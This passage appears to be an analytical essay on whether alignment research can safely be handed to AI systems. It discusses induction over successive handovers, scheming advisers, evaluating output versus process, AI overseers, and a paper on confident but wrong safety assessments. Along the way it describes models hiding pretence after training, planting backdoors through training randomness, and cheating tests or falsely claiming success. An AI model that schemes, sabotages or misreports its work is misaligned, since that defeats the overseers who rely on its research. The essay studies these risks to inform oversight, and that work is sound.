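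Showing that a model isn't pretending is the hard part. If developers find signs of pretence and train the model until they disappear, they may have removed the pretence or only taught the model to hide it better. Developers also can't rehearse a job that would take people years, so their tests may not resemble it closely, and an AI could fail at the job without ever having pretended. Similarly, a genuinely conscientious translator might do a lot of harm running a hospital.

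### Passing soundness from one stage to the next

One reply is that people don't need to test the whole job in advance, because a sound group of AI agents would preserve its own soundness. The agents would test one another as their work became harder, and repair any faults they found. Written out, this is an argument by induction:

1. At the start, the agents keep themselves safe at least as well as human overseers would.
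2. If they do so at one stage, they will also do so at the next.
3. Therefore they will do so at every stage.

The reasoning isn't circular, and people can support the first premise with their own tests. The second premise is harder to support. People can check whether soundness carried over at early stages, but at later ones perhaps only the agents can judge this, and relying on their report would be a circular check. People could instead extrapolate from the early stages, which avoids the circularity but assumes that the later stages resemble the early ones.

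The argument also shows, at best, only that the agents will do as well as human overseers, who might do badly. And it assumes that the agents won't all make the same mistake. A bad argument that persuades one copy of a model may persuade every copy, whereas a human overseer might have seen the problem. The agents would have to share no more faults with each other than with the people they replace. Copies of one model are unlikely to meet this requirement, given the experiments in which identical AI judges on a panel persuaded each other to abandon correct answers.

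A small chance of failure at each handover adds up over a series of them. If a developer makes ten handovers in a row, each to a more capable system, and each has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance that each handover is sound | Chance that all ten are sound |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

For the whole chain to reach 99%, each of the ten handovers would therefore have to be about 99.9% certain. The same multiplication limited the nested oversight scheme. The result also depends on whether the handovers are independent. If all ten rely on a single assumption that is 95% likely to be true, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance for the whole chain is also 95%. If the later systems are harder to judge, the chance for the whole chain could be well below 60%.

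Supporters of the induction argument can reply that errors needn't accumulate, because a later system may repair what an earlier one got wrong. Suppose each sound system still has a 5% chance of producing an unsound successor, but each unsound system has a 50% chance of producing a sound one. The tenth successor then has about a 91% chance of being sound. Repair is plausible for ordinary mistakes, such as a badly designed test that a better researcher would notice. It is much less plausible for a hidden aim, because a system with such an aim might deliberately pass it on. Repair also doesn't help if an unsound system does irreversible damage before anyone replaces it.

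### Asking a system whether to trust it

Developers could instead build an AI adviser and ask whether they should hand the work over to it. If the adviser knows more about AI safety than they do, ignoring its opinion seems wasteful.

An AI adviser's recommendation to hand work over to AI is a circular check on its trustworthiness, because a scheming adviser could recommend the same thing, just as a knave would claim to be a knight. The recommendation can even count against the adviser. Suppose the developers think there is a 90% chance that it is trustworthy. A trustworthy adviser might recommend the handover 80% of the time and more research the other 20%, while a scheming one would always recommend the handover. If the adviser recommends the handover, the odds that it is trustworthy fall from 9 to 1 to 7.2 to 1, or about 88%.

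An AI adviser's recommendation to wait is more useful than a recommendation to hand work over. A scheming adviser that wants control has little reason to recommend waiting, so developers can usually take that advice seriously. They can also ask the adviser to propose experiments that people can run themselves, though they would still have to worry about any it chose not to mention.

### Judging the work or its source

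Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. His example is a string theory textbook written by professors. A reader could work through the equations, which is output-focused evaluation, or consider who the professors are and how they work, which is process-focused evaluation. Most real judgements mix the two, and the process matters more when the output is hard to check.

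People often have good evidence about how a human colleague produces work, because they know him and have reason to think he is doing his best. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so people need to be better at checking its output. To evaluate how an AI produces its work, Carlsmith suggests studying how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to those they can't, and using tools to examine what happens inside the model. A scheming model could mislead people in the first kind of study, and perhaps in the second if it can manipulate its own activations. If neither method is robust to scheming, people have to rely entirely on checking the output.

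How well people can evaluate research depends on its type. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. People have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology, and he thinks a lot of alignment research is similar. Companies also want to automate other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

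He is more worried about *conceptual research*, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples, and disagreements in them can last a very long time. Einstein's theory of relativity is highly abstract, but it isn't conceptual in this sense because it made predictions that people could test. An overall strategy for AI safety may not make any such predictions until it is too late.

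Carlsmith therefore proposes automating experimental research first and using it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, AI systems could run many experiments on debate or improve the tools for reading activations. He recognises that this could become circular, because if building the first trustworthy AI researcher required a lot of conceptual work by AI, another AI would have to do that work. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do enough of it themselves. But he accepts that any argument for the safety of such a system will be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many different results into one estimate of the risk.

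### Whether checking is easier than doing

Hopes of supervising AI systems that do research often rest on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", as Leike (2022) puts it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Football fans can tell which team is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones that they couldn't build. For many mathematical puzzles, checking a solution appears to be much easier than finding one. If alignment research is similar, people can leave most of it to AI and focus on judging the results.

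Leike's closest comparison is with academic reviewing. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, since reviewers may share blind spots. Leike himself says that the figures concern getting a paper accepted, not whether accepted papers advance knowledge.

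He also gives counterexamples. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is really yours. Buyers of food supplements can't check what is in them without expensive laboratory equipment, and he notes that such markets often fill with poor products. Deliberate deception makes checking even harder. A malicious system could plant a secret weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If people can't safely run code to see what it does, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

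In such cases, Leike would discard whatever people can't rigorously evaluate, even if it might be correct. This loses some useful work, but he thinks developers can accept that in alignment research, where the system doesn't have to compete in a market. He is wary of trusting a model on hard tasks just because it did well on easier ones, which he calls "flying blind". His position on this is stricter than the process-focused approach.

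He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who found a solution could not convince the others. Carlsmith's distinction weakens this argument. People who judge a colleague's work usually have some evidence that the colleague is trying to get it right, so they might be able to evaluate research from a human but not the same research from an AI.

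A broader objection is that any plan in which one powerful AI oversees another is brittle. Its designers can prepare for the failures they expect, but something they haven't thought of will go wrong. In most engineering, somebody would notice and fix it. Here, people are using the overseer because they can't see the problems themselves, so nobody may notice. If they had a reliable way to detect a hidden aim in the model being overseen, they could have used it on the overseer.

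Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts, for instance by storing several copies of a file, and AI checkers might be combined in the same way. Both methods work only if the parts don't all fail together. For files, engineers have a well-developed theory of how data gets corrupted, and they can put the copies in different cities. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI models fail, or knows how to make two models' failures as independent.

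Another reply is that an imperfect overseer is better than none. This is often true, provided the overseer doesn't add risks of its own and the developer would have deployed the new model anyway. If the developer is deploying the model because the overseer approved it, the overseer should be compared with not deploying the model at all. The objection can also be too broad, since something unforeseen could go wrong with any plan, including one that relies on humans alone. It is a good reason to prefer plans that let people notice and reverse mistakes, but it doesn't show that every use of an AI overseer will fail.

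### A confident safety assessment that is wrong

Most of these worries concern systems that deceive people on purpose. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that handing alignment research over to AIs could end in disaster even if none of them are scheming. They consider a plan in which people and copies of one AI, Agent 0, study whether its successor, Agent 1, is scheming. If the answer is reassuring, Agent 1 helps to study Agent 2, and so on. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming.

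This plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe. In the second case, the developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and ask whether the research could look convincing and still be wrong.

They think it could, because it involves tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. Unclear criteria alone aren't enough to cause trouble. People reliably recognise buses in photographs, although nobody can write an exact rule for doing so. It is much harder to say what an experiment on a small test model shows about a more capable one. Developers can't settle this by giving the more capable model a chance to do serious harm and watching what happens, so they have to rely on indirect measures and judge how relevant these are.

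Somebody must then combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they raise the odds against scheming to 1,024 to 1, which leaves a 0.1% risk. Now suppose that, after reading them, the developers are only 90% sure of the shared theory, and that the papers provide no evidence if it is false. The risk is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. Developers who require 99% confidence that the agent isn't scheming would therefore approve it only if they overlooked the shared theory, even though every paper may have reported its own result correctly.

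Papers can share assumptions that nobody has noticed, and the connections between them can change. For example, if a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. Developers could ask an AI to pick a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but they would have to trust its choice.

Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to find when AI agents do the work:

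- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice.
- Agents can make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.
- Agents with the same parameters, training methods and data are likely to produce research with related errors.
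- Agents can produce far more research than people can, and connections are harder to spot in a larger body of evidence.
- A solution for systems much more capable than people may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea abandoned after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This is persuasive for catastrophic failures, but smaller faults come to light in ordinary use and may reveal some of the mistaken assumptions in time.

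One of the two remedies they consider is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over. An agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, might also become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. And to find out whether the skill has carried over, people would have to judge the new tests, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place.

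The other remedy is to improve the judging, for instance by using debate to split a hard question into easier ones. Some of these will still require difficult judgements, such as how much weight to give a particular experiment, but splitting the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Combining the answers is the bigger difficulty. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing method satisfactorily combines probabilities that depend on one another. They suggest borrowing from forecasting and safety engineering, where experts already map how pieces of evidence are connected.

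Carlsmith, who defends automation, would reply that agents can do a lot of useful experimental work before anyone needs them to make the hardest judgements. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people would make most of these judgements at first, but point out that even routine experiments involve many small decisions about what to test and how to report it. Both sides agree that combining the evidence is partly a matter of judgement. They disagree more about whether people can keep doing it themselves as the evidence grows.

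A defender could also say that human researchers make undetected errors, so what matters is who makes more. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research, and they don't measure either rate. The figures they cite are for cruder failures. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can often catch this behaviour, so these figures are weak evidence of how many subtle errors get through.

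Some of the experiments they propose would help to measure this. Researchers could give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known results. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many another team finds with AI assistance. Developers could then use the share of errors found when estimating *p*, but only for the kinds of error the first team thought to hide.
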